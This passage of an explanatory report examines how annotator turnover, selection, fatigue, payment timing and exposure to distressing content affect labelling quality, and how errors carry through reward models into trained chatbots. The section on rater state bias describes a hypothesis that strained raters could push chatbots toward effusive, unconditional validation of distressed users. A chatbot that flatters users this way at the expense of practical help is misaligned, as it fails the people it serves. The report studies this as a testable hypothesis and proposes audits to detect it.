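| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Many workers improved over their first few tasks, which took about four minutes each, and then leveled off. After that they mainly got faster. The time for each check fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

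Accuracy here means agreement with a majority of other workers, which leaves out other kinds of quality. Workers' writing became more repetitive, and about 7% of those describing images fell back on phrases that would suit almost any picture. Such phrases can be correct but of little use for training a model. The workers were also a favourable group, since they lived in the US, had approval rates of at least 95%, earned about $6 an hour and could stop whenever they were tired. Those whose work was getting worse may have left before reaching 100 tasks.

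Practice also made annotators faster but not more consistent in a much smaller project, in which three people labelled the sentiment of tweets. According to *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they disagreed more often in the later batches about whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

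*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* shows that people who judged building entrances for wheelchair access became more accurate as they worked through their 100 photographs, but mainly on photographs of barrier-free entrances. Practice did little to reduce the more common mistake of missing a barrier.

### Choosing good annotators instead of keeping them

If accuracy barely changes with experience, a vendor loses little when an annotator leaves, provided that it can find someone equally good. Hata and colleagues found that a vendor can judge a worker's accuracy early. When they predicted how accurate each question writer would be at the end of her time on the project, their predictions were off by 6.9 percentage points if they guessed the overall average for everyone, but by only 3.4 if they used each person's accuracy on her first five tasks. They concluded that keeping workers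 longer increases the amount of work they do but doesn't improve its quality.

Judging a newcomer on five tasks took about 210 votes, because each task contained 14 questions and answers and three other workers checked every one. A vendor with high turnover has to keep paying for these checks. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises that crowd work may need the same heavy checking throughout a project because new people keep arriving, whereas managers can relax it for stable teams that are doing well.

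Choosing people carefully is less likely to be enough when a task requires substantial training. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined 346 agreement scores from 96 studies of language annotation, such as choosing the meaning of a word or transcribing speech sounds. Trained annotators agreed 81% of the time and untrained ones 70%. Agreement was 86% after intensive training, which typically lasted at least two days, and 75% after a short introduction.

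These comparisons are between projects that also differed in other ways, and the figure for intensive training comes from only five studies. A trainer can also teach everyone the same mistake. But if training does help, turnover can lower quality even where people learn nothing from practice alone. Two days of training take up a fifth of the working time of someone who stays for two weeks, and less than 1% for someone who stays for a year. Katya, the writer whose Mercor project paused two days after she started, would barely have finished such a course. A vendor that expects people to leave soon has little reason to train them.

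Training may not fully replace experience. Bayerl and Paul cite a 2003 study of people rating how nasal a voice sounded, in which experienced raters, with or without the same training, were more reliable than trained beginners. They also warn that the effects of training fade, and recommend regularly checking agreement and retraining people.

Specialist knowledge improved agreement in some tasks but not others. Experts and novices (who were mostly linguistics students) both averaged 81% agreement across all the studies, but when choosing word meanings, experts reached 88% and novices 73%. In marking the rhythm and intonation of speech, both groups agreed among themselves 87% of the time. Mixed groups agreed only 78% of the time, apparently because experts and novices heard different things. If veterans and newcomers on an annotation project differ in a similar way, a team that constantly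 takes on new people will produce inconsistent labels even if everyone is careful.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured learning on a hard, subjective task, recognising social influence, by having annotators label material before and after the main part of the work. Experts' chance-corrected agreement with one another rose from 0.383 to 0.405, while non-experts' stayed at about 0.29. The rise is small, but it fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a field before practice can improve their judgment. Both groups also changed many of their earlier labels. Some changes may reflect learning and others inconsistency, and agreement scores can't separate the two.

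Rubric writing seems even less suited to a five-task test. A single task can take hours, so the test would take days of an expert's time and a reviewer's. It would also miss knowledge that people can gain only on the project. The Surge AI expert who reworded a criterion against alliteration had to learn how a particular grading model interpreted the criterion. A newly hired poet, however talented, would have to learn this from scratch.

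*A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) suggests giving applicants five to ten images to label before any training, and accepting only those who finish them reasonably well. It also recommends retaining annotators, warning that few stay until the end of a large project and that losing people who have built up valuable skills is inefficient.

### Devices built after payday

The strongest evidence that turnover itself damages quality comes from a factory in China. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020) traced nearly 50 million mobile devices back to the assembly line and week that produced them, then counted repairs and replacements over at least four years of use. Workers tended to wait for their monthly pay before quitting, so about 2.9% left in the week before the pay week and 9.3% in the week after it. Devices made in the week after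 were 10.2% more likely to fail than those made in the week before, which would raise a 5% failure rate to about 5.5%.

Payday causes a wave of resignations without changing the device's design, which let Moon and colleagues estimate the effect of the resignations. Each extra percentage point of weekly turnover made failures about 0.75% more common, after adjusting for workload and the factory's growing experience with the product. Payday could affect the work in other ways, so they also looked at the remaining weeks. Lines that lost more people still built less reliable devices, but failures rose by only 0.21% to 0.44% per point. The researchers take this as a sign that experience matters, and that the rise after payday wasn't just due to the most capable workers leaving then. That remains uncertain, because the most capable workers may be the first to leave in any week.

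Each device had passed automatic tests at every stage of assembly, because the faults were too slight to detect and emerged only with use. Labels can similarly pass the gold questions and the review but still cause a model to make mistakes on cases that nobody checked.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Assembly-line workers depend on one another, so when someone quits, experienced colleagues may have to move to the most critical stations while a newcomer settles in. A crowdworker labelling comments at home can quit without disrupting anyone else's work. The comparison fits vendors' teams better, because their experienced members answer questions and review beginners' work.

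Even if label errors responded to turnover exactly as device failures did, the effect would be modest. A team that replaces 30% of its workers each month loses about 8% a week, and one that replaces 5% loses just over 1%. If each percentage point of weekly turnover raised the number of errors by 0.75%, moving from the higher rate to the lower would cut an error rate of 15% to about 14.3%. This is a guess, but a vendor could measure the effect by comparing the errors clients later find with each team's turnover at the time of the work.

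### Insecurity and the people who stay

Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment on one mild form of insecurity, the risk of rejection. They had 1,134 workers check descriptions of images and mixed in test questions with known answers. The system rejected a task if the worker's recent score on the test questions fell below a threshold, unless the worker had answered all of that task's test questions correctly. The threshold was 96% for some workers and 70% for others, and only some could see their score.

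Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference between them, but the threat affected which workers stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the strict threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped once their score fell below it. Almost all the workers facing the lenient threshold carried on after a period of poor performance, and they often recovered.

This suggests that workers have a natural level of accuracy and leave when it isn't good enough, but the task gave them little room to do better or worse. The test questions were deliberately obvious, such as whether a woman in a white dress was "a very tall sailboat". Ho and colleagues' proofreaders, who had the harder job of finding spelling mistakes, did work less thoroughly when their payment was guaranteed. The threat of losing the pay for one four-minute task is also very different from the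 threat of losing a job.

Insecure work also leaves people short of money, and money worries might distract them. Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues tested this in *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (2024) with 408 low-income men in rural Odisha, India, who stitched leaves into disposable plates. The job lasted two weeks and paid by the plate. Some men received all their pay at the end. Others received most of it four days early, which changed when they were paid but not how much. Many of them used the early pay the same day to pay off loans or buy food and other household goods.

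From the next day, the men with early pay made 6.9% more plates. They also appeared to make fewer mistakes, judging by signs of inattention in the plates, such as unnecessary leaves and pairs of holes where someone had pulled out a misplaced stitch. These lapses fell by 0.08 standard deviations overall, which could have been chance. The fall of 0.13 among the poorer workers was more convincing. A higher piece rate also increased output but had no detectable effect on lapses, which suggests that the men paid early were thinking more clearly, not just trying harder.

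(The result also makes the factory study more convincing. If being paid makes people more attentive, the workers who remained after payday should have built better devices, not worse ones.)

The effect on mistakes was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. If annotators' error rates had a standard deviation of five percentage points, a change of that size would be less than half a point. The effect might not appear in richer countries, because Kaur and colleagues note that a 2016 study of low-income Americans found no difference in mental performance before and after payday. Their measure of mistakes also captured wasted effort more than faulty plates. A misplaced stitch slowed the worker down, so he had good reason to avoid it, whereas an annotator may never learn that she mislabelled a comment. Money worries could therefore increase errors more in annotation than in plate-making, but this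 experiment cannot show whether they do.

The closest match in data work is a platform that pays workers only after inspecting their work, as Chinese platforms often do. Paying those workers sooner would relieve the same kind of strain. The plate-makers' experiment provides less evidence about the effects of fear of dismissal, since all the men had two weeks' work and knew when it would end. A vendor could test those effects directly by hiring annotators at one rate of pay, promising a random half of them three months' work, renewing the others week by week, and comparing the two groups' answers to the same items.

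### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

A vendor that recruits quickly, like one with high turnover, doesn't know how good most of its workers are. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that helped train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. As Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, specialists were supposed to do the work, but the documents describe contributors "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information" and submitting reasoning produced by a chatbot.

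Former contractors told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees that clients had asked for. One manager in charge of approving contributors' work recalled receiving 800 spammers at once and not having enough people to catch them. Many spammers got paid anyway, and some whom Scale caught came back by disguising their location. Memos called for excluding contributors from whole countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have removed honest workers as well as spammers.

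Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies. A spokesperson told Inc. that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents describe what people submitted, while Scale was describing what it delivered. Neither side said what share of the delivered data was spam. Landymore wonders whether the gibberish explains the poor quality of Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence that it does.

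Careless selection seems to explain the bad data in this case more than low pay does, although Landymore and some others treat the case as proof that badly paid gig work produces bad data. One former contributor said that "people made so much money" because the company "just hired everybody who could breathe". The threat of losing future work couldn't deter people who were able to return under another identity, and longer contracts for the same recruits would only have kept the spammers on.

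Selecting workers more carefully at that speed would have taken a lot of reviewers' time. Reviewing five tasks from each of 800 newcomers would take about 670 hours at ten minutes per task. A vendor with a stable team would already know which workers were reliable.

Some buyers seem to have noticed a difference between vendors. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, but Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* cites several unnamed sources who said that researchers in Meta's TBD Labs considered Scale's data low-quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. The article notes that Scale built its business on a large, low-cost workforce doing simple labelling, and has since tried to attract experts. The researchers' complaint may therefore be about expertise as much as turnover. Mercor, which they preferred, is also the company that cancelled Katya's project.

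## Fatigue and distress as sources of error

An experienced annotator in a secure job may still label badly at the end of a long day or after an hour of viewing violent images. Fatigue is easier to study than distress because a company can compare the same annotators' labels at different times without asking how they feel.

### Microsoft Bing's judges

Some of the best data come from *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), which analysed several hundred thousand ratings of web pages by people who judge results for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Judges rated how well each page answered a search on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The system handed out the available pages in random order, so there was no obvious reason for the pages to get better or worse as the hours passed.

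The scores still varied with the time of day. They were lowest between about 2 and 6 a.m., at 3.8 points below the overall average, and highest in the morning and early afternoon, at 2.7 points above it. The difference is as large as if one rating in four had moved up a step. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for differences between judges, so it was not only due to different people working at night. The day of the week mattered less, and its effect varied by country. American judges were much more generous at weekends, and Spanish judges gave very low scores on Mondays.

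Scores also rose by about 1.1 points for every hour that a judge kept working, equivalent to one rating in 23 moving up a step. They became more alike too, and judges spent less time on each page. Thomas and colleagues think the judges were getting tired. Practice could explain the extra speed, but it wouldn't explain the higher, more similar scores. The guidelines asked judges to check several qualities, such as the expertise behind a page, and a tired judge may find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check.

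This explanation has some difficulties. The researchers admit that their interface may have made the higher ratings easier to click. The drift also reversed at night, when scores fell the longer people worked, so fatigue can't simply make judges generous. The pages had no answer key, so the study shows that ratings changed with the time, but not when they were most accurate.

Even so, changes of this size can mislead a developer. Two versions of Bing usually differ by a few points at most, so if judges scored the old version before dawn and the new one at lunchtime, the new one could look better when it wasn't. Individual judges differed by far more than this (the middle half of them spanned about 15 points), but averaging across hundreds of people largely removes those differences, while it doesn't remove a swing that everyone shares.

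These judges also had better conditions than most annotators. Microsoft paid them by the hour, gave them tens of pages of guidelines and examples, tested them before they started, and audited their work. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training and more reason to hurry. That is plausible, but they had no such group to compare. Hata and colleagues studied long-serving Mechanical Turk workers, whose work hardly declined in quality over months, perhaps because they could stop whenever they were tired.

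### A sudden drop in April 2021

One of Bing's quality measures normally moved by about 0.1 points from day to day, but in April 2021 it fell by almost 1.5 points practically overnight. The cause was a few days of ratings, mostly from judges in a small number of countries. Microsoft hadn't changed the judging system or the workload, and its team knew of no change to the search engine that could explain the fall. When the team collected new ratings, the score returned to normal.

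The scores dropped just as a major religious festival began, and most of the countries with the biggest changes had many people who observed it. Thomas and colleagues suggest that some judges were tired or hungry because of fasting or altered routines.

They also say they will never know, because they couldn't interview the judges. The records don't show who was observing the festival, who was fasting or how anyone had slept. It was also a single event, and anything else that happened in those countries that week would fit the timing equally well. Comparing several years of festivals would be a better test, particularly if the dates moved and the drop moved with them. Even then, a festival changes many things at once, and the fasting studies the researchers cite don't always find that fasting makes decisions less accurate.

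### What the annotator saw earlier

An annotator's judgment also depends on the items that came before. Among Bing's judges, those who rated their first page "perfect" were 47% more likely to use that rating again later in the session. This effect faded after about ten pages.

Earlier experiments differ on the direction of this effect. Thomas and colleagues cite one in which people who had first seen 20 high-quality documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower, on a four-point scale, than people who had started with poor ones. In another, seeing one perfect document made people more likely to call the next one perfect too. Randomising the order of items won't stop either effect, but it keeps them from always favouring the same items.

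In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson measured how often assessors contradict themselves. They took five document collections that assessors had judged for search engine tests and looked for pairs of almost identical documents. Among pairs where the assessor had judged at least one document relevant, 15% to 19% had conflicting labels. The figure reached 24% when assessors also had to distinguish partly relevant documents from highly relevant ones.

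The contradictory pairs were further apart on average in all five collections, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In one collection, about 133 documents separated the contradictory pairs, compared with 32 for the consistent ones. Fatigue might be responsible, but assessors may also have forgotten how they had applied the rules earlier, or changed their minds about what was relevant. A break might help a tired assessor, but one who has forgotten her earlier decisions needs to see them again.

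### Sleep, naps and breaks

The closest thing to an experiment on annotators' sleep is a trial with data-entry workers in Chennai, India. For *The Economic Consequences of Increasing Sleep Among the Urban Poor*, Bessone, Rao and colleagues (2020) hired 452 low-income adults for a month and measured their sleep with wrist-worn devices. People in the city typically spent eight hours in bed but slept for five and a half, waking 31 times a night.

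The researchers gave randomly chosen workers advice, encouragement and items to make sleeping at home easier, and paid some of them to sleep more. These workers slept 27 minutes longer each night and spent nine minutes less a day at work. Experts surveyed beforehand had predicted that an extra half-hour of sleep would increase output by 7%, but the extra sleep had no detectable effect on productivity, mental performance or well-being.

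Short naps in the office helped more. Workers who could take a half-hour nap in the afternoon slept for about 14 minutes, and their attention at work improved by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a worker from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The evidence for this improvement was borderline, and productivity rose by only 0.04 standard deviations. Workers who napped earned slightly more than those who had to take a break without sleeping, but less than those who worked through the half-hour. An annotator on a piece rate would therefore probably lose money by napping when she could be working.

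The trial doesn't show that exhaustion is harmless. The extra sleep at night was as broken as before, which may explain why it didn't help, and laboratory studies have found that sharply cutting people's sleep seriously affects their attention. Data entry also requires less judgment than deciding whether a joke is a threat, and a rise in productivity doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. *Effects of a Short Daytime Nap on the Cognitive Performance*, a review of the wider research, notes a lack of data from real working conditions.

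The evidence on tedium is also mixed. Thomas and colleagues cite two studies of repetitive online tasks in which people grew more bored and tired but did not consistently do worse work.

### What harmful content does to the people who label it

There is much more evidence that harmful material distresses people than that it makes them inaccurate. Most of this evidence concerns content moderators, who decide what a website should remove. Their work closely resembles annotation, and their decisions can become training data.

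*In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes James Oyange, who took what he thought was a call-centre job in Nairobi and ended up reviewing violent and abusive posts for social media companies. Afterwards he would look at strangers in the street and wonder if they were capable of what he had seen in the videos. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that link content moderation to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

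The share of moderators who become ill is less certain. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) wrote in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* that "we really do not know" how common PTSD was among them. Much of the testimony came from journalists' interviews and lawsuits, which can show that the harm is real but not how widespread it is. Milder material can also upset people. Das and colleagues mention annotators who had nightmares after labelling ordinary news articles for a language research project in 2000.

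Monitoring can add to the strain of the content. Some moderators told a reporter that constant checks on their accuracy were as stressful as a quota. A developer who responds to distress-related errors with more checks could therefore make the distress worse.

Few of these accounts include error rates. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, the study of misogynistic tweets, one of nine workers interviewed said she had to leave her computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech, because it was exhausting even if she stayed emotionally detached. Another said that on days when he was fed up with how sensitive everyone was, he might label a tweet "not hate speech". These interviews give good reason to suspect that mood affects labels, but the researchers compared workers' accuracy with their politics and personalities, not with their distress.

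### Three ways distress could change a label

An upset annotator might look away from a disturbing item, or skim it, and miss what is wrong with it. She might instead become more vigilant and see threats in harmless jokes. Or she might become numb after months of reading abusive content, so that an insult she would once have flagged now seems mild.

These reactions would produce different errors. Suppose each comment gives the annotator an impression of how severe it is. For harmless comments the impressions average 0, for harmful ones they average 2, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. She flags anything above 1. If she looks less closely, the average impression from harmful comments might fall to 1. If she becomes vigilant, she might flag anything above 0.5, and if she becomes numb, only what is above 1.5. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments, the results would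 be:

| | Harmful comments she flags | Harmless comments she flags | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistressed | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Avoidance | 50% | 16% | 67% |
| Vigilance | 93% | 31% | 81% |
| Numbing | 69% | 7% | 81% |

A vigilant annotator and a numb one can be equally accurate, but a filter trained on the vigilant annotator's labels would remove too much, while one trained on the numb annotator's labels would remove too little. If a team included both kinds, the number of comments it flagged might look almost normal. Researchers therefore have to count misses and false alarms separately.

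### Blurred and grey images

Experiments with protective tools come closest to testing these predictions, because they change how much harmful material people see. Das and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to sort images into sex and nudity, graphic violence, and safe content. Some workers saw clear images and others saw blurred ones. Some of those in the blurred group couldn't remove the blur, while others could adjust it with a slider, click to clear small areas permanently, or hover the mouse to clear them temporarily.

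| Version | Accuracy compared with clear images | Workers who said the job would drain them emotionally |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur, slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, clicking | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hovering | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Workers who couldn't remove the blur made more mistakes because they couldn't see. The differences in accuracy for the three adjustable versions could all be due to chance. Hovering worked best overall, since workers reported significantly less exhaustion than with clear images, were just as accurate, and took about as long. Clicking seemed to make people more exhausted, so a badly designed tool may add to the strain.

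The workers who hovered were no more accurate than those who saw everything, which suggests that distress was not causing many errors. But each person judged only nine images, three of them safe, and six disturbing images are too few to make anyone numb. The researchers had also removed anything ambiguous. The workers were predicting how they would feel if this were their job, and their mood, on a general measure, did not differ significantly between the versions.

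Google tested similar tools on its own moderators during their normal work. Das and colleagues report that *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, found that showing images in grey improved moderators' mood, and that they still flagged the most violent images effectively. Blurring irritated them, even though they could hover over an image to see the original. Park and colleagues report that neither change harmed performance. This is better evidence about real moderators than an experiment with nine images. It suggests that grey images can protect moderators without harming their performance, but it doesn't show that calmer moderators make fewer mistakes.

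Protecting people from disturbing video is harder because video contains more visual detail. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* describes tests of six techniques, two of which significantly reduced negative emotions. One showed pleasant videos between the disturbing ones, and the other made the footage look like a cartoon.

### Softened hate speech

Text hurts people through its meaning, so blurring doesn't work for it. Park and colleagues built a tool that hides the group a comment attacks and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. They recruited 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had worked as moderators, to delete or keep 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments, a second saw them with the target hidden, and a third saw them with milder phrases. The fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the original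 words.

The errors in this table are approximate, worked back from each group's average scores. Mood could range from −24 to +24.

| Version | Mood, before and after | Hateful comments missed, out of 50 | Harmless comments deleted, out of 50 | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.0 → 2.0 | 19 | 2 | 18 |
| Target hidden | 10.7 → 2.7 | 23 | 2 | 18 |
| Milder phrases | 10.4 → 0.2 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 26 |
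| Both, with originals on request | 10.4 → −0.3 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 25 |

Everyone's mood fell sharply in under half an hour, which the tool didn't prevent, and all four groups became more tired. Yet 75% of the people who saw milder phrases said the change had protected their well-being. They may have been wrong, or the benefit may have been something the mood questionnaire didn't measure. In interviews, some people said they valued having time to prepare for the original words.

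Overall accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and the differences between groups in how many hateful comments they missed could be due to chance. All the groups missed far more hateful comments than they wrongly deleted. Avoidance or numbing could explain this, but participants may also have had a narrower idea of hate speech than the people who created the answer key. The experiment had no group that judged only pleasant comments, so it can't show how much the hateful material contributed to the misses or to the fall in mood.

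The tool did change one kind of label, the rating of how hateful each comment was on a scale from 1 to 5. The hateful comments averaged 3.94 among people who saw the originals and between 3.56 and 3.66 in the other groups, including the one that could reveal the original words. A developer who needs only keep-or-delete labels might accept this, but one training a model to grade severity would get systematically lower scores.

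### Numbing and long exposure

Experiments that last less than an hour can't test whether people become numb. But some of those who saw the original Korean comments worried that hateful opinions might start to seem normal. After reading comments about some baseball players, one woman began to wonder whether they had really done something wrong, which she hadn't thought before. That kind of persuasion would make a moderator more lenient without dulling her feelings.

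*Awe versus aww* studied people with longer exposure. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts, and some saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks. The pictures helped little. The longer people had worked as moderators, the more negative their experience of the task, which is the opposite of emotional numbing. Many of those who found the work hardest have probably quit, leaving a more resilient group, so the true effect of long exposure could be worse. But this doesn't settle how long exposure affects the labels, because someone can feel worse and still apply a laxer standard.

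The three predictions therefore remain largely untested. Das and colleagues reduced exhaustion but compared only overall accuracy, while Park and colleagues measured misses but failed to make any group less upset than the others. A company could run a better test without exposing anyone to more harm than usual. It could randomly move half of its annotators to a queue with much less harmful material for several weeks, give everyone the same test comments, and count misses and false alarms separately.

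The test comments should come after a batch of ordinary ones. Otherwise a mild insult might look acceptable only because the previous 20 comments were much worse, just as people rated documents lower after seeing 20 good ones.

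## Whether labelling errors survive checking and training

Some of the mistakes that tired, hurried or upset annotators make will get past the gold questions and the reviewers. Many of these do little harm, because a model learns patterns that hold across thousands of examples, and random mistakes don't form a pattern. When annotators keep making the same kind of mistake, though, the model learns it along with the correct patterns.

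### How much random error a model can take

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and careless clicks reverse a share η (eta) of all ratings at random. The share of ratings that favour A is then

(1 − η) × 0.8 + η × 0.2.

The reward model turns that share into a gap between the two answers' scores:

| Ratings reversed | Share favouring A | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
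| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap shrinks, but A stays ahead until half the ratings are wrong.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets. Their reward models became less confident but mostly still ranked the same responses higher, and kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the damage because guessing is right half the time. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

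Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how labelling errors affect finished models. They trained small models on preferences with known error rates and counted how often the models' answers beat those of the starting model (the win rate). When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the models at a 45% error rate and made them worse only at 50%.

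Real data may be close to the steep part of this curve. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one benchmark were wrong. A week of worse labelling would therefore harm a team with a 37% error rate much more than a team at 10%.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, had a reward model pick the best of 20 answers, then asked GPT-5 whether the pick was better than the starting model's ordinary answer. These are the win rates after they reversed some of the labels, on top of whatever mistakes the data already contained:

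| Model and task | None reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

A developer with a lot of data can discard some of it with little loss. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If that rule held exactly, discarding half of 300,000 comparisons would reduce the improvement by only about 3%. The pattern also held when they drew the labels with realistic noise, which reversed 33.6% of them, although they suspect that noisy data needs more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear. Their labels came from a large model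 standing in for human raters, so the test did not include habits that human raters share.

### From a three-point lean to a different chatbot

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider what would happen if strain changed raters' preferences in a consistent direction. They suspect that raters worn down by distressing work may come to favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation.

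Take two answers to a user in distress, one effusively sympathetic and one more measured. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater picks the sympathetic answer, f the share of ratings that come from strained raters, and δ (delta) the amount by which strain raises that probability. The average across all ratings is

p̄ = p₀ + fδ.

If unstrained raters split evenly between two answers, strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of them, and a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, then the expected share of ratings for that answer is p̄ = 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53. Hiring more raters under the same conditions makes the estimate of that share more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.50.

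The reward model converts this into a change in the gap between the two scores, Δr:

Δr = log(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) = log(0.53 / 0.47) − 0 ≈ 0.12.

The next step, reinforcement learning, penalises the chatbot for drifting from its starting point. If λ is the strength of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the sympathetic answer by e^(Δr/λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. A chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would now give the sympathetic one 77% of the time, although only 53% of the ratings favoured it. With λ = 1, it would give that answer 53% of the time, matching the ratings.

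A weak penalty also amplifies raters' sound judgments, which limits the damage. Suppose unstrained raters had preferred the measured answer 60% of the time. With λ = 0.1 and two answers that were equally likely before training, training on their ratings would set the odds of the sympathetic answer at about 1 to 58. Training on the strained raters' ratings would raise those odds to about 1 to 17, so the chatbot would still nearly always give the measured answer. A small bias toward one answer matters most when raters would otherwise like both about equally.

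Correcting for random error doesn't remove a consistent bias and can make it worse. Wang and colleagues propose a training method that widens the gaps that random reversals have shrunk, and it raised one of the win rates in the table above from 69.1% to 77.5%. But the same arithmetic would raise the strained team's 53% to 55% if a developer assumed that 20% of ratings were random reversals, and to 65% if the developer assumed 40%.

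### How 1,000 raters can count as 48

Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a queue of upsetting material may make similar choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk borrow a formula from survey research to estimate how much information this costs:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

To estimate how many independent raters a grouped sample is worth, divide the total number of raters by D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the ratings of people in the same group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D = 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. If each of 1,000 raters judges one comparison, their ratings contain about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

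The correlation makes the three-point lean harder to detect but doesn't change the lean itself, which would be there even if every rater worked alone. With 1,000 independent ratings, the typical sampling error in a 50% share is about 1.6 percentage points, so a developer might notice a three-point shift. With 48, the error is about 7.2 points, and the shift would be indistinguishable from chance differences between groups.

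Developers usually check a reward model by setting aside some of the ratings and testing whether the model predicts them. If those ratings come from the same strained team, the check won't reveal the team's bias, because learning that bias helps the model predict the ratings.

### What would test the hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers. Nobody has measured f, δ or ρ for the raters who train chatbots, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation. They make five predictions:

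- The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
- In finished models, the validating style is strongest in replies about trauma or loneliness and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
- Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most in their replies to distressed users.
- Affected models spend more of those replies on validation and less on steering the user towards practical help.
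- When a message falls between a request for support and a safety risk, affected models are more likely to offer support than a stock refusal.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that would put 200 prompts to each model, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five replies to every prompt. Software would then measure features such as how soon a reply validates the user's feelings. Anyone can run this audit on a public model, but it can't establish the cause of any pattern it finds. As they acknowledge, a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose.

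Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that vendors and developers keep private. Even with those records, a comparison could be misleading, because raters with long exposure might also have received different tasks. A controlled experiment, subject to ethical review, could compare the same people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions.

### Measured effects on labels and models

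*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of random and systematic errors using simulated raters. A language model played 14 characters, such as a professor and a child, and scored answers from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the scores. It explained about 58% of the variation before errors were introduced, and still explained more than half when 30% of the raters scored erratically. When half of the raters were consistently too generous or harsh, or avoided extreme scores, it explained less than 40%.

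This comparison exaggerates the danger for preference data. A rater who gives every answer two extra points still ranks them in the same order, so her error would disappear if she only had to pick the better answer. But a bias towards one style of answer would remain, because it can change which answer she picks.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with real annotators and trained models. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. One version asked about hate and offence on a single screen, and the other four used separate screens. All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets. The single-screen group called 51.6% of them offensive, and the other groups called between 54.4% and 59.0% offensive.

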